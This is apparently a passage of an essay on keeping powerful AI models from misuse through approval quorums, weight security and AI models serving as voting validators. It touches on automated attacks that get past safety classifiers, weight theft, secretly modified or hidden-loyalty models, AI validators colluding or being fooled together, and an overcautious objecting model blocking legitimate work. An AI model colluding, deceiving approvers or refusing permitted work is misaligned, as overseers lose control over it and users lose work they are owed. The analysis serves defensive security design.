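Attackers improve, so a good test result can go out of date. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that no classifier is perfect, after outside testers found a few potentially effective ways past its own. It has since compared an automated attack system with participants in its bug bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took one or two days rather than weeks or months. The developer benefits from finding these flaws first, but an adversary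 could build a similar system.

A designer should therefore not count a model as a keyholder who will always refuse. Its refusal may stop many usurpers, but it doesn't add a fixed number to the recruits a usurper needs.

Weights are also easy to copy, and someone who has a copy needs no further approval to use it. Anthropic warns that thieves could run stolen weights on their own computers, where it could not monitor their use. RAND says that whoever obtains the weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". If the invented company lets someone take a copy after four people approve a single test, those four have in effect approved everything that person later does with it. The approval should instead allow a limited session on the company's own servers.

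The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, and a thief would have to go unnoticed for that long, whatever approvals they had obtained. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

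Cryptography can still help with parts of the problem. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might secretly modify a model after training. This would be harder if the company could check that each output came from a particular set of weights, and by October 2026 it had a prototype of such a check. It could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model, but not whether the approved model already had a hidden loyalty.

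Some powers cannot be divided into shares. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how used to build AI systems. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. The report identifies 44 ways it could leak. A researcher who knows how to build a model without guardrails keeps that knowledge after moving to another company, though building one also requires data and computing power.

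The closest substitute for splitting a secret is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting know-how. At the two highest of their five security levels, it may involve isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow research and could make approvers easier to deceive, because someone who knows only one part of a project may not recognise a harmful request.

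The authority to give orders is even harder to divide. A company can require four signatures for one action while its chief executive still decides promotions, budgets and reporting lines. If a reorganisation moved two more approvers under the executive in the example, the count would fall from three to one without any change to the approval system. The company could suspend the votes of the two who moved and still require four approvals, but then two absences among the other five would block a request.

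### Giving votes to AI models

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose using AI models as the voting parties. At least 3*f* + 1 models would run in parallel to tolerate *f* faulty or malicious ones, and the system would act only when enough of them agreed. They compare this to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers that could outvote a faulty one and a fifth as a backup.

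In one example, five programs help drive a car. Four identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so under a majority vote the car keeps going. That rule makes sense if the lone program is usually wrong, but it is a poor one if that program might be the only one to detect a disaster. The same applies to votes on whether to approve dangerous uses of a model.

deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers, because identical copies could all fail in the same way. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from an earlier report, that such diversity also hinders deliberate collusion. Even untrustworthy AI systems should find it hard to conspire, he writes, if there are many of them with different objectives and limited communication, and if one defector can ruin the plan. Developers can also give each system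 a single decision to make and keep it ignorant of the others' circumstances.

The human committee in the example meets few of these conditions. It is small, its members can talk freely and see one another's decisions, and a plot can succeed without three of them. AI systems may be easier to isolate because a developer can control what they read and remember, but the person who sets those controls could direct the whole group.

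Drexler's argument is about systems that might choose to cooperate. Systems can also make the same mistake without communicating. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) examines this problem using a group of AI validators, models that judge a proposed change and sign their verdicts. In its example, an operator requests permission for an account to alter a live system. Every validator follows the voting rules and honestly approves, but the change breaks a security boundary they all overlooked.

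He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who approved can prevent this. The same valid signatures could accompany a proper or an improper request, so a rule that accepts the proper request must also accept the improper one. Preventing it requires some other assurance, such as a reliable test of the request itself or a limit on how many validators can make the same mistake.

They therefore add two quantities to the usual fault bound *f*. One, here called *e*, limits how many rule-following validators will approve the same improper request. The other, *u*, limits how many will fail to give a usable approval to a proper one. An improper request can then get at most *f* + *e* approvals, while a proper one can count on *n* − *f* − *u*, so the number of approvals required, *k*, must satisfy

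*f* + *e* < *k* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*.

A threshold of four or five works for seven validators when one is malicious, *e* = 2 and *u* = 1. If all seven are copies that one request can fool, then *e* = 7 and no threshold works.

### Why copies count as one party

Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of improper requests. Under a 4-of-7 rule, seven validators with that error rate would wrongly approve about 0.02% if their mistakes were independent. Seven copies that always made the same mistake would approve 5%, no better than one copy. He and Yu prove more generally that if a flaw makes at least the threshold number of copies approve an improper request, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance that the flaw appears, however many copies there are.

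Copies of a model also share a controller. If the invented company replaced three human approvers with copies of a model maintained by the executive's staff, the executive would control three approvals, plus those of any human subordinates on the committee. Even with no such subordinates, he would need to recruit only one more approver. The defender should therefore count the three copies as a single keyholder, whoever can retrain or instruct them.

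Models from different suppliers are better, but they may have been trained on similar data. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for AI approval systems, assumes that validators from one model family may be highly correlated unless tests show otherwise. It measures how often pairs of models fail together and uses the results to choose a more varied group.

He and Yu warn that measurements of pairs can miss the danger. Suppose two committees each have three models, A, B and C, and face the same four improper requests:

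| Improper request | Models fooled in one committee | Models fooled in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In both committees, each model is fooled twice and each pair fails together once, so testing the models individually or in pairs gives the same results for both committees. If all three models must approve, the first committee never approves an improper request, while the second approves one in four. If two approvals are enough, the first committee approves three improper requests and the second approves one. A developer therefore has to test the whole committee under the approval rule it will use.

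Even that test may give overly optimistic results if it uses ordinary requests. He and Yu note that an average error rate offers no guarantee when an adversary can choose the request. A usurper needs to find only one request that fools enough models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI and blockchains published two months before theirs, listed the right fault bound for AI validators as an open problem. He and Yu supply conditions and a method for estimating the missing numbers, but each committee would still need its own estimates.

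### Letting models object

It is safer to let AI models hold up a request but not supply any of the required approvals. The invented company would still need four human approvers, so a fooled or corrupted model could not reduce the number of people an attacker must recruit. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, though that is a different task from approving access to a dangerous model.

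The drawback is that one overcautious model can stop everyone's work. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which proposes a language for dividing software work between people and AI, accepts this risk because people can see and investigate a wrongful objection but may not notice a wrongful approval. If seven models each independently object to 2% of legitimate requests, together they will hold up 13% of those requests. The paper's design can let a model still under evaluation comment without the power to block.

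The company must also decide who can override an objection. If the executive can do so alone, the models may alert other people but cannot stop him. If an override requires the same four approvers, the count stays at three, and all seven should receive the objection before any of them decides.
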